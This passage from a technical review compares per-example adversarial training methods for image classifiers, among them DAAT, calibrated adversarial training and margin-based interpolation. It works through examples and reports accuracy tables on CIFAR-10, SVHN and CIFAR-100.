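| Classifier | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best on clean points | 98.0% | 54.7% |
| Blended covariance | 95.6% | 62.6% |
| Identity covariance | 83.4% | 61.2% |

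The blend lowers clean accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with almost 15 for the full switch. The table also shows a difficulty for DAAT, because the classifier that is most accurate on clean points is the least robust. It relies on a direction that is easy to exploit with a small perturbation. In simulations with perturbation sizes of 1, 3 and 5, Yang and Xu found that adaptive radii kept the learned boundary closer to the clean one. That preserves clean accuracy, but in this model it would also preserve some of the vulnerability.

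### Delayed correction

The running example shows how the update behaves. Suppose that ρ is 0.05 and τ is 2, that the weights are frozen, and that both networks give the same scores. The secure example stays at radius 8, since it never crosses the boundary. The vulnerable example does this:

| Epoch | Radius | Score difference | s | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.149 | 2.7 |
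| 2 | 2.7 | −0.46 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.149 | 2.7 |

The rule does not converge to 6, the radius that just meets the threshold. At radius 8, the margin is about three times the threshold, so the rule cuts the radius to a third. This cut is too large because the first five units of radius produce no margin. Reducing the radius by two units would have been enough. Even if the radius starts at 6.1, it goes to 5.6 and then to 8, where the cycle begins.

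The correction also comes late when the boundary is moving. DAAT uses batches of 128, so training makes roughly 390 weight updates before returning to the same CIFAR-10 image. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* argues that this delay can make margin control less precise, and instead finds the margin within the same training step. The example suggests that the delay is only part of the problem, since the rule overcorrects even when the boundary has not moved.

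It is unknown whether real radii cycle like this. Yang and Xu plotted the sizes of all training perturbations and found them spread widely between 0 and 8, whereas those of standard training and FAT lay at the surface. Such a spread could come from radii that had settled or from radii that jumped back and forth. Cycling might do little harm, because the network would train on both a weak and a strong version of the image.

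The example assumes that a margin of zero sends the radius back to its maximum of 8. The paper doesn't state this, but it is the natural reading because ρ/s grows without limit as s approaches zero. The paper places s strictly between 0 and 1, yet s is exactly zero whenever the calibration network classifies the example correctly, and the update then divides by zero. Yang and Xu link to a code repository, but *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* reports that the code is unavailable, so it can't be used to check the assumption.

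An alternative rule in the same paper avoids the division:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\varepsilon,\; (1 - s + \rho)\,\varepsilon\big)$$

The linear rule gives the full radius at s = 0, which fits that reading. On the vulnerable example, its radius settles near 7.4 without cycling, but with a margin of 0.12, more than twice the threshold. Yang and Xu also tried choosing the radius from five fixed values (0, 2, 4, 6 and 8). The original rule performed best of the three rules. They suggest that its use of the previous radius smooths the changes, though in the running example the original rule produces much larger jumps than the linear rule.

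If the calibration network misclassifies an image even without perturbation and s stays at 0.5, the radius shrinks tenfold each epoch, from 8 to 0.8 to 0.08. This probably explains why some perturbations in the trained model were smaller than 0.0001 of the pixel range, or about 0.03 in units of 1/255. The supplement's examples of such images tend to have blurred textures and complex backgrounds. For these images, DAAT ends up close to MMA and IAAT, which leave misclassified images unperturbed.

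### Choosing and raising the threshold

Yang and Xu tried five thresholds from 0.01 to 0.4 and temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. At a given temperature, a larger threshold generally raised accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy. The best clean accuracy was 88.31% and the best accuracy under FGSM was 64.56%, both at temperature 2 but with different thresholds.

To get both benefits, DAAT raises the threshold during training. On CIFAR-10 the threshold starts at 0.05, rises to 0.2 at epoch 75 and to 0.3 at epoch 90, and training ends at epoch 120. The vulnerable example has a margin of 0.149 at radius 8, so its radius would stay at 8 from epoch 75 on. For images like this one, DAAT becomes standard adversarial training for the last 45 epochs.

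The main results give 88.31% and 64.56% for a single network trained with this schedule. These are also the two best values from the search, but there they came from different thresholds. The paper doesn't explain the match.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Yang and Xu trained ResNet-18 networks and also combined DAAT with TRADES and MART. The test radius was about 8.

| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | SVHN: clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
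|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.66% | 47.83% | 43.66% | 92.74% | 54.89% | 51.09% |
| FAT | 88.26% | 46.52% | 43.28% | 93.53% | 52.98% | 50.63% |
| DAAT | 88.31% | 48.89% | 44.32% | 93.82% | 56.24% | 52.33% |
| TRADES | 81.98% | 53.70% | 49.22% | 88.99% | 57.38% | 50.82% |
| DAAT with TRADES | 83.55% | 54.57% | 49.83% | 90.28% | 58.59% | 50.59% |
| MART | 80.67% | 53.87% | 49.73% | 89.91% | 58.00% | 50.12% |
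| DAAT with MART | 83.87% | 54.02% | 49.82% | 92.16% | 59.68% | 50.66% |

DAAT raises clean accuracy in every pairing, by 1.1 to 3.7 points. Its effect on accuracy under AutoAttack is small, ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.2. Higher clean accuracy with no clear loss of robustness is still a good result, and a better one than FAT's in the same table.

But the baseline is weak. The ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues trained with full PGD scored over four points more than DAAT under AutoAttack, though its clean accuracy was almost six points lower. Even the PGD gain is uncertain, because a figure in the DAAT paper shows standard training at 49.03% under PGD-20, slightly above DAAT. On SVHN, FAT scores higher under AutoAttack than under 40-step PGD (49.85%), although AutoAttack should be the harder test. Half-point differences in these columns probably mean little.

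DAAT does better in the remaining comparisons, but they are less controlled. A ResNet-18 trained with DAAT scored 46.01% under PGD with 1,000 steps, almost five points above IAAT's published result, which comes from a different training setup. A WideResNet-32-10 trained with DAAT scored 50.53% under PGD-20, over four points above FAT's published result, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

In one variant, the radii could grow to 10, so secure images could be perturbed by more than the test radius. PGD-20 accuracy rose from 48.89% to 51.72%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.31% to 86.93%. Yang and Xu don't report an AutoAttack result for this variant or compare it with a uniform radius of 10.

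### Calibrated adversarial training

Huang and colleagues correct an excessive perturbation without storing a radius or waiting an epoch. Their method, calibrated adversarial training, first runs an ordinary attack to get a perturbation δ and then weakens it pixel by pixel:

$$x'_{\text{cal}} = x + M \odot \delta, \qquad 0 < M_{ij} < 1$$

An auxiliary network produces the mask M from the image and the perturbation, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. For CIFAR-10 this network is itself about as large as a ResNet-18. It trains alongside the classifier, with this loss:

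$$\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'_{\text{cal}})\,\|\,f(x')\big) + \beta_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'_{\text{cal}}),\,y\big)$$

The first term keeps the prediction close to the one under the full attack, and the second moves it back towards the correct class. The aim is to keep the image inside its true class. The loss uses the classifier being trained in place of the hypothetical perfect classifier, whereas DAAT uses its calibration network.

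The weight β₁ balances the two terms against each other, so the crossing margin has no fixed limit. Suppose the mask weakens the whole perturbation evenly and minimises its loss exactly. In the running example, a β₁ of 0.05 then reduces the vulnerable example's radius from 8 to 7.35, and a β₁ of 0.3 reduces it to 5, exactly on the boundary. But a β₁ of 0.3 also reduces the secure example's radius from 8 to 6.2, even though that example never crossed the boundary and DAAT would leave it at full strength.

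A mask can reduce the perturbation by different amounts at different pixels, whereas DAAT's smaller radius restricts every pixel equally. On MNIST, the masks kept most of the perturbation in the background and reduced it on the digit. Huang and colleagues expect masks to give more varied training examples because they can bring the image back to the boundary at many different points.

The classifier's own loss resembles TRADES, with β as the weight of the penalty, but its clean loss counts more for images the network is unsure of. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, for the version that generates δ with the C&W attack:

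| Network | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Standard | 83.0% | 52.9% | 50.9% |
| | Calibrated, β₁ = 0.05 | 84.2% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| | Calibrated, β₁ = 0.3 | 88.1% | 51.5% | 48.8% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Standard | 86.1% | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| | Calibrated, β₁ = 0.05 | 86.4% | 59.7% | 56.0% |
| | Calibrated, β₁ = 0.3 | 89.3% | 55.1% | 52.6% |

The smaller network's gain shrinks from 2.4 points under PGD to 0.4 under C&W, while the wide network still gains 1.8 points under C&W. Huang and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack, but they did run Square Attack, which left the smaller calibrated network with 56.3% accuracy. This is higher than its accuracy under PGD, as one would expect without gradient masking. Huang and colleagues mistakenly write that it is lower, and conclude from this that gradient masking is ruled out.

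Their most useful experiment compares two ways of raising clean accuracy. Starting from 84.1% clean and 55.6% PGD-20 accuracy, they either lowered the penalty weight β or raised β₁ to weaken the perturbations. Both changes reduced PGD-20 accuracy to 51.1%, but clean accuracy reached 88.0% with weaker perturbations and only 86.8% with the smaller penalty. In the C&W version the advantage was smaller, with 88.1% and 51.5% for weaker perturbations compared with 87.6% and 50.8% for the smaller penalty. Adapting the perturbations therefore worked better than lowering the penalty weight, at least under PGD. The comparison doesn't include a smaller uniform radius, which would weaken the perturbations without adapting them to each image.

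## Searching for the strongest perturbation under a margin threshold

DAAT trains on a perturbed image before measuring how far it has crossed the boundary, and corrects the radius an epoch later. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, apply the margin threshold within the same training step. They run PGD once at the full radius, then move back in a straight line towards the clean image until the crossing margin is close to the threshold. They designed the method for datasets of mostly unlabelled images, but the search works the same way when every image is labelled.

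### One attack and a bisection

For each image, Ye and colleagues want the largest radius at which the worst perturbation still respects the threshold:

$$\max\ \varepsilon_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \varepsilon_i \le \varepsilon_{\max}, \quad d(x'_i) \le \rho, \quad x'_i = \arg\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_i} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

Here d is the crossing margin, and ε_max is a cap on the radius that applies to all images. Solving this directly would mean running PGD again at every candidate radius, for every image in every epoch. The cheaper approach is to shrink a single PGD result:

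$$x'(\alpha) = \alpha\,x_{\text{pgd}} + (1-\alpha)\,x, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Halving α halves the change to every pixel, and so halves the radius. The bisection starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If the margin there is below ρ, the midpoint becomes the lower end; otherwise it becomes the upper end. After K rounds, normally three, the algorithm returns the upper end.

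Unlike the bisection that Ding and colleagues use in MMA, this one looks for a positive margin and never lengthens the perturbation.

One of the shortcut's two assumptions is that the margin doesn't fall as α rises, at least for most images that the network classifies correctly when clean and wrongly after PGD. Otherwise, bisection could stop at the wrong crossing. Ye and colleagues plotted the margin along the line for 20 random training images from each of three datasets, at epochs 40 and 70. The curves generally rose, though not always strictly.

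The other assumption is that a shrunken perturbation is about as harmful as one that PGD finds at the smaller radius. To test it, they ran PGD again at each image's reduced radius and divided the loss of the interpolated image by the loss of the new PGD image. Over all the training images, most ratios were close to 1. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, whenever the bisection leaves the perturbation at full strength, the comparison is between two PGD attacks at the same radius, and the ratio is close to 1 whether or not the assumption holds. A histogram of the ratios for only the shrunken perturbations would be a better test.

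### The margin with and without a true label

The margin of a labelled image is the same difference in softened probabilities that DAAT uses, but the probabilities come from the network being trained, and there is no calibration network.

An unlabelled image has no true class to compare with. A separate *teacher* network, trained without any attacks, supplies a *pseudo-label* ỹ, which is its list of class probabilities for the clean image. The margin then subtracts an average of the softened probabilities s, weighted by the pseudo-label:

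$$d(x') = \max_k s_k - \sum_j \tilde{y}_j\, s_j$$

If the teacher is certain, this equals the labelled version. If the teacher is unsure, the margin can be positive even when the network agrees with the teacher, and it can then fall as the perturbation grows.

This can make the bisection return the wrong radius. Suppose the secure example has no label and the teacher gives its correct class a probability of 88%. With two classes and a temperature of 2, the margin is 0.076 on the clean image, 0.060 at radius 4 and 0.040 at radius 8. The full perturbation, at radius 8, satisfies a threshold of 0.05. But the search tests radius 4 first, where the margin is too high, and keeps shrinking the perturbation until it returns radius 1. The most secure image gets the weakest attack because the network is more confident than the teacher.

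At that threshold, the problem can't arise if the teacher gives its top class a probability of at least 95%, because the margin then stays below 0.05 as long as the network predicts the same class. The CIFAR-10 teacher is probably that confident on most images. The CIFAR-100 teacher classified only 59.72% of test images correctly, so its confidence is likely to fall below 95% more often. Ye and colleagues don't discuss this case.

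### Three rounds on the running example

Take the vulnerable example with its true label, a threshold of 0.05, a temperature of 2 and a maximum radius of 8. The exact answer is again r = 6. The three rounds go as follows:

| Round | α | Radius | Score difference | Margin | New interval for α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.2 | just under 0.05 | 0.75 to 1 |
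| 3 | 0.875 | 7 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.75 to 0.875 |

The algorithm returns the upper end, r = 7, where the margin is about 0.10, twice the threshold, although the margin at the lower end almost equals the threshold. The secure example has a margin of zero in all three rounds, so the upper end never moves and the example's radius stays at 8.

Returning the upper end turns ρ into a lower limit on the margin whenever the search shrinks a perturbation, because any upper end that the search has tested has a margin of at least ρ. In their supplement, Ye and colleagues describe ρ as controlling the minimum margin, which fits their algorithm but contradicts their formula.

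The overshoot is at most ε_max / 2^K, which is one unit of radius here. A fourth round would give r = 6.5 and a sixth r = 6.125, and each round takes one forward pass. Three rounds are fairly coarse, because FAT with a step size of 2 can overshoot the boundary by up to two units and three rounds of bisection only halve that.

If the network clearly misclassifies an image before any attack, no point on the line meets the limit. The upper end then falls in every round, and the image gets an eighth of the full perturbation.

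### The training loss

The loss resembles TRADES, but it divides the penalty between the interpolated image and the full PGD image:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\tilde{y}\big) + w\Big[\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x'(\hat{\alpha}))\big) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{pgd}})\big)\Big]$$

The fraction the search returns is α̂, and w is the weight of the penalty. For a labelled image, ỹ is the true label. Setting β to 1 trains only on interpolated images, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training with full perturbations. Ye and colleagues used 0.4 on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on SVHN and 1 on CIFAR-100. (A variant that also weights each image used 0.5 on CIFAR-10.)

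On CIFAR-10, 60% of the penalty has no limit on the crossing margin. For the vulnerable example, the KL divergence is 0.29 at radius 8 and 0.22 at radius 7. With β at 0.4, the combined penalty is 0.27, about 10% lower than without interpolation, so interpolation is unlikely to have a large effect on the trained network.

The threshold also doubles to 0.1 at epoch 75 of 100. The margin in the third round on the vulnerable example is then just below the threshold, so the search returns r = 8. From then on, both parts of the penalty use the same image, and the method trains on this example as if there were no threshold.

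### A floor and a cap can pick the same point

FAT's objective, with its minimum margin and lowest loss, looks like the opposite of this one. Zhang and colleagues give a version of the FAT objective in class probabilities, which makes the two easy to compare:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p_y(x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_k p_k(x') - p_y(x') \ge \rho$$

Maximising the true class's probability is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss.

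Suppose the perturbation grows along a fixed line, and both the loss and the margin rise steadily once it has crossed the boundary. Let r* be the radius at which the margin equals ρ. Both objectives then have the same solution, r*, because it has the lowest loss of the radii the floor allows (r* and above) and gives the strongest perturbation of those the cap allows (up to r*). If the margin never reaches ρ within the maximum radius, both objectives give the full-strength perturbation.

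The thresholds also have to match. For two classes, a margin of 0.05 in probabilities at temperature 2 is equivalent to 0.10 in ordinary probabilities and 0.20 in logits. The vulnerable example's r* is 6 with any of these thresholds, as long as the margin is measured in the same units as the threshold.

The objectives can differ on real images, where perturbations can point in many directions. With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin, so FAT's objective has the same value at every point with a margin of exactly ρ, regardless of its distance from the original image. The cap in Ye and colleagues' formula selects the nearest such point, because the largest region that never exceeds the threshold ends where it first touches one. When ρ is zero, this point gives MMA's shortest successful perturbation.

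They can also differ if the margin doesn't rise steadily. If the margin passes ρ at radius 4, falls back below it, and passes it again at radius 7, the cap on the whole region gives 4, but the largest α on the line that meets the limit gives 7.

This weakens Yang and Xu's argument that FAT's objective selects the weakest adversarial examples and that these carry too little information for robust training. The same objective with a larger ρ would select stronger examples, so their objection is really to the size of the threshold and to FAT's rule of stopping at the first wrong answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that FAT's objective is similar to theirs.

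Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, also use a floor with the least loss, but they set it on the loss itself:

$$\delta = \arg\min_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \ge \rho$$

Their attack starts at radius 0 and adds 2 units at a time, with up to three PGD steps at each radius, until the loss reaches a threshold ρ or the radius reaches a maximum. The threshold has no fixed relation to the decision boundary. With ten classes, the cross-entropy at the boundary is 0.69 if two classes share all the probability, and 2.30 if all ten are equally likely. With ρ = 1.5, their usual choice, the attack can therefore stop before the boundary on one image and well past it on another.

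Training failed to converge when ρ was above 2.2. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A simpler explanation is that 2.2 is close to 2.30, the loss from giving all ten classes equal probability, so the attack keeps going until the network does little better than guessing.

### Where each method stops

Yu and colleagues group FAT, MMA, IAAT and CAT together as methods that stop the attack once the network misclassifies the image. In the running example, these methods treat the vulnerable image similarly but differ widely on the secure one. As in the earlier examples, the table uses frozen weights, steps of one unit for IAAT and CAT and two for FAT, and a maximum radius of 8 for all methods except MMA, DyART and IAAT.

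| Method | What sets the strength | Vulnerable: radius | Vulnerable: score difference | Secure: radius | Secure: score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed radius | 8 | 0.6 | 8 | −1.4 |
| MMA and DyART | Nearest boundary point | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| IAAT | Stored radius, up to the boundary | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| CAT, original rule | One step beyond the stored radius | 6 | 0.2 | 9 | −1.2 |
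| FAT, τ = 0 | First wrong answer | 6 | 0.2 | 8 | −1.4 |
| FAT, τ = 1 | One step after the first wrong answer | 8 | 0.6 | 8 | −1.4 |
| Strength-adaptive, floor of 1.5 | Loss | 8 | 0.6 | 8 | −1.4 |
| DAAT, ρ = 0.05 | Margin in the previous epoch | 8 and 2.7 in turn | 0.6 and −0.46 | 8 | −1.4 |
| Calibrated, β₁ = 0.05 | Balance of two losses | 7.35 | 0.47 | 7.7 | −1.46 |
| Interpolation, exact | Margin of 0.05 | 6 | 0.2 | 8 | −1.4 |
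| Interpolation, three rounds | Margin of 0.05 | 7 | 0.4 | 8 | −1.4 |

FAT with τ = 0 perturbs the vulnerable example exactly as far as the margin threshold would, without measuring the margin. This match is a coincidence of the step size, but the two would also agree if the boundary were at 4.1, where three rounds of bisection and FAT would both return r = 6 with a score difference of 0.38. At this resolution, a boundary-crossing method and a margin-bounded one can give the same result.

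### Raising the maximum radius during training

Ye and colleagues also change ε_max over time, because they consider a radius of 8 too harsh for an untrained network and perhaps too mild for one that is nearly trained. Their LINEAR schedule raises ε_max from 0 to 8 over the first 50, 60 or 70 epochs and holds it there. Their CURIOUS schedule raises it to a peak of 10 or 12 and then drops it back to 8 for the remaining epochs.

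In the running example, when the schedule sets the maximum radius to 10, the interpolated part of the penalty uses radius 10 for the secure example, but bisection reduces the vulnerable example's radius to 6.25 to meet the margin threshold. The rest of the penalty uses the full PGD image, so it still perturbs the vulnerable example at radius 10, where the score difference is 1.

They tested each component on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-5, using true labels for 4,000 images and pseudo-labels for the rest. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The schedules are LINEAR over 60 epochs and CURIOUS with a peak of 10 at epoch 70.

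| Schedule | Interpolation | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 8 | No | 82.65% (0.18) | 55.94% (0.12) | 50.68% (0.13) |
| Constant 8 | Yes | 82.78% (0.25) | 56.02% (0.20) | 50.90% (0.22) |
| LINEAR | No | 83.28% (0.09) | 56.29% (0.19) | 50.66% (0.05) |
| LINEAR | Yes | 83.85% (0.31) | 56.34% (0.14) | 50.52% (0.21) |
| CURIOUS | No | 82.54% (0.18) | 56.40% (0.09) | 50.85% (0.05) |
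| CURIOUS | Yes | 83.31% (0.25) | 56.72% (0.02) | 51.21% (0.15) |

In the table, interpolation does not improve robustness to AutoAttack under every schedule, although Ye and colleagues conclude that it consistently improves robustness. Interpolation adds 0.22 points with a constant maximum radius, subtracts 0.14 with LINEAR and adds 0.36 with CURIOUS. The first two changes are within about one and a half standard errors of zero. The gain with CURIOUS is about four standard errors, but three runs per setting give only a rough estimate of the spread.

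The effect on clean accuracy is more regular, with gains of 0.13, 0.57 and 0.77 points. Interpolation weakens the attack on vulnerable images, so one would expect clean accuracy to rise.

LINEAR does nothing for AutoAttack accuracy without interpolation. Pang and colleagues had likewise found no benefit from a gradual start at radius 8.

The choice of schedule matters at least as much as the threshold. With interpolation on, Ye and colleagues compared a constant maximum radius, three LINEAR schedules and six CURIOUS ones. AutoAttack accuracy under CURIOUS with a peak of 10 was 50.49% when the peak came at epoch 50, 51.00% at epoch 60 and 51.21% at epoch 70. They call the last of these the best setting, but a peak of 12 at epoch 70 was slightly more robust, with 51.41% under AutoAttack and 56.76% under PGD-20. Its clean accuracy was almost a point lower, at 82.42%.

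The main results use one of the strongest of these ten settings, which probably overstates the gain slightly. The paper also doesn't compare CURIOUS with a constant radius slightly above 8, so the benefit may come from the radius rising and falling, or simply from training at a larger radius for a while.

### Results with few labels

For the main experiments, Ye and colleagues kept 4,000 labels each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1,000 for SVHN, under 1.4% of its training images. They trained the teacher with FixMatch. When the network is at least 95% confident in its prediction on a lightly altered image, FixMatch uses that prediction as the label for a heavily altered copy. The CIFAR-10 teacher correctly classified 95.08% of clean test images and none under AutoAttack.

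They added interpolation and a CURIOUS schedule to two existing methods. Robust self-training (RST) applies a TRADES-like loss to the true labels and pseudo-labels. The other method comes from Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low-Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization*, and gives each image its own penalty weight:

$$w(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_c \tilde{y}_c\,p_c(x) + \tfrac12 \sum_c \tilde{y}_c\,\big(1 - p_c(x')\big)$$

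The weight is highest when the network's prediction matches the pseudo-label on the clean image but not on the attacked one. With certain labels and full PGD at radius 8, the vulnerable example gets a weight of 0.69 and the secure one 0.58. Weighting therefore emphasizes the vulnerable example more, while interpolation weakens the attack on it.

| Dataset | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
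| CIFAR-10 | RST | 82.65% | 55.94% | 50.68% (0.13) |
| | RST with interpolation | 83.31% | 56.72% | 51.21% (0.15) |
| | Weighted | 84.21% | 55.35% | 51.67% (0.18) |
| | Weighted with interpolation | 84.61% | 55.92% | 52.00% (0.08) |
| SVHN | RST | 91.07% | 59.92% | 49.12% (0.10) |
| | RST with interpolation | 91.40% | 60.50% | 49.83% (0.07) |
| | Weighted | 90.98% | 59.92% | 45.00% (4.16) |
| | Weighted with interpolation | 93.68% | 62.31% | 53.21% (0.11) |
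| CIFAR-100 | RST | 50.60% | 30.89% | 26.18% (0.16) |
| | RST with interpolation | 50.65% | 31.22% | 26.39% (0.06) |
| | Weighted | 53.45% | 30.83% | 25.10% (0.04) |
| | Weighted with interpolation | 53.99% | 31.29% | 25.79% (0.08) |

Every figure improves, most by less than a point. The weighted method gains more than eight points on SVHN, but its baseline there varied a great deal between runs. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the weighted baseline trained for 200 epochs with two cuts in the learning rate, while the new version trained for 120 epochs with one. On CIFAR-100, both trained for 200 epochs, and the gain was 0.69 points.

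A separate experiment on CIFAR-10 tested the parts of the weighted version. With a constant maximum radius, LINEAR and CURIOUS, interpolation changed AutoAttack accuracy by 0.01, 0.01 and 0.23 points and raised clean accuracy by 0.14, 1.10 and 1.43 points, respectively. So in both versions, interpolation has its clearest effect on clean accuracy, and helps against AutoAttack mainly when the maximum radius goes above 8.

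The missing labels seem to reduce robust accuracy very little on CIFAR-10. The supervised version of the method, trained with true labels for all 50,000 training images, reached 50.99% under AutoAttack on the same architecture.

The method added 5% to 9% to training time across all datasets and both versions. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 3.06 minutes, compared with 2.89 for RST. Running a fresh ten-step PGD attack in each of the three rounds would have roughly quadrupled the computation needed to generate perturbations.

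### How the threshold and β interact

Ye and colleagues varied the starting value of ρ from 0.025 to 0.1, doubling it at epoch 75 in each case. In the running example, starting thresholds of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 give the vulnerable image radii of 6, 7 and 8, so this range runs from just past the boundary to the full perturbation.

When β = 1, only the interpolated images are perturbed, and ρ has a clear effect. Raising it increased accuracy under AutoAttack but lowered clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20. This supports the objection that weak examples don't prepare a network for AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues attribute both drops to the more aggressive perturbations. That explains the lower clean accuracy, but training on stronger attacks should not normally make a network less accurate under PGD. More likely, some of the PGD accuracy at low thresholds was specific to PGD.

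With β = 0.4, accuracy under both attacks was highest at ρ = 0.05. The full PGD images already supply strong perturbations, so the interpolated ones can be milder. The CURIOUS schedule with a peak of 10 improved the results for every threshold at both values of β.

Similarly, clean accuracy and PGD-20 accuracy rose with β, while AutoAttack accuracy peaked at β = 0.4. Ye and colleagues say that the interpolated images contribute more to clean accuracy and PGD robustness, and the full PGD images more to robustness against AutoAttack. This fits poorly with their argument that the threshold makes training examples strong enough to produce robustness against AutoAttack. Examples made with the threshold are stronger than those that stop at the boundary but weaker than ordinary PGD examples, and on CIFAR-10 the best results needed both interpolated and full PGD images.

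Yu and colleagues also found that weakening the perturbations on easily fooled images lowered accuracy under AutoAttack but not under PGD-20. They set the loss floor at 1.5 and kept the maximum radius at 8, so no image could get a stronger attack than in standard training. On a PreAct ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD-20 barely changed, from 52.59% to 52.87%, and clean accuracy rose from 82.02% to 82.97%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.23% to 45.54%. Their threshold differs from the one in margin-based interpolation, but the 2.7-point drop suggests why training only on limited perturbations is risky.

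### Work since 2024

As of April 2025, the only version of *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* was the first, from 27 November 2024. Later papers on per-example strength have tended to add other signals to the margin or replace it. *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling* (2025) sets each image's radius from several factors, and one of its stated aims is to estimate the distance to the boundary without computing it explicitly. This saves little computation compared with interpolation, which measures the margin with three forward passes.

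*Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes learning the radius during training. It criticises IAAT and MMA for relying on static rules that consider only one factor. The rules are fixed, but both methods update the radii throughout training.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks images by the network's confidence and sets each radius from the ranking. It also softens the label based on the radius and whether the perturbed image fooled the network. This method is closer to CAT than to a margin threshold, because a ranking only compares images with one another and doesn't limit how far any of them crosses the boundary. The loss floor appears again in the journal version of *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2026).

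Research on training with few labels has shifted towards pseudo-label quality and more complete perturbations. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* reports that earlier methods neglect the quality of the pseudo-labels and do worse when fewer than 5% of images have true labels. Better pseudo-labels should also help margin-based interpolation, since the margin is distorted when the teacher is unsure. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, argue that existing attacks disturb too few of the fragile patterns a network relies on, and that training needs more complete perturbations. A margin threshold instead limits perturbations on images near the boundary, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) still describes how to treat those images as an open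 question.

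## Which examples should get the stronger perturbation

A margin threshold weakens the attack on vulnerable images and leaves secure ones at the shared maximum radius. Other methods choose directly which images to attack harder. Some perturb vulnerable images less, because a large change may turn such an image into a picture of something else, making its label wrong. Others perturb vulnerable images more, because these images determine where the decision boundary lies.

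A method can treat images differently in three ways:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\, L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, t_i), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_i$$

A method can change an image's radius ε, its weight w in the loss, or the target t that the network learns for it. Standard adversarial training uses a radius of 8, equal weights and the true label. Most of the methods below change more than one of these, so it is hard to tell which change produced their results.

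### Larger radii for secure images

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian propose two formulas that need no search for the boundary. The first, in Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, is the margin-weighted perturbation budget (MWPB):

$$\varepsilon_i = 8\,\exp\!\Big(\alpha\,\big[p_y(x_i) - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x_i)\big]\Big)$$

The p's are the class probabilities for the clean image. With α at 0.58, the setting for standard training on CIFAR-10, the radius can range from about 4.5 for a confidently misclassified image to 14.3 for a confidently correct one.

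MWPB strengthens the perturbation for secure images, but also for every other image that the network classifies correctly. In the running example, with two classes, the secure image gets a radius of 13.5 and the vulnerable one gets 10.5. The vulnerable image's score difference rises from 0.6 to 1.1, so MWPB pushes it farther past the boundary than standard training does.

The second formula, SDWPB, replaces the bracket with a kind of standard deviation around the true class's probability:

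$$\varepsilon_i = 8\,\exp\!\left(\alpha\sqrt{\tfrac1C\textstyle\sum_k \big(p_k(x_i)-p_y(x_i)\big)^2}\right)$$

C is the number of classes. The root is never negative, so no radius falls below 8. Oddly, the root also means that with ten classes and α = 0.62, a confidently misclassified image gets a radius of 9.7, while an image for which the network assigns every class the same probability gets 8.

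Both methods train at radius 4 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and apply the formula only after that. These are results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, radius 8 | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| MWPB, α = 0.1 | 88.93% | 56.25% | 51.67% |
| MWPB, α = 0.58 | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |
| MWPB, α = 1.2 | 83.75% | 59.69% | 53.50% |
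| MWPB, α = 0.58, no gentle start | 84.39% | 58.71% | 53.87% |
| SDWPB, α = 0.62 | 86.09% | 59.36% | 54.08% |

A gain of two points under AutoAttack is large for a per-example method. The row with α at 0.1 helps explain it. Every radius in that row lies between 7.2 and 8.8, so training is nearly uniform after a gentle start. Clean accuracy is 2.7 points above the baseline, and AutoAttack accuracy is about the same as the baseline's. The gentle start therefore seems to raise clean accuracy, while the larger radii seem to raise robustness and lower clean accuracy somewhat.

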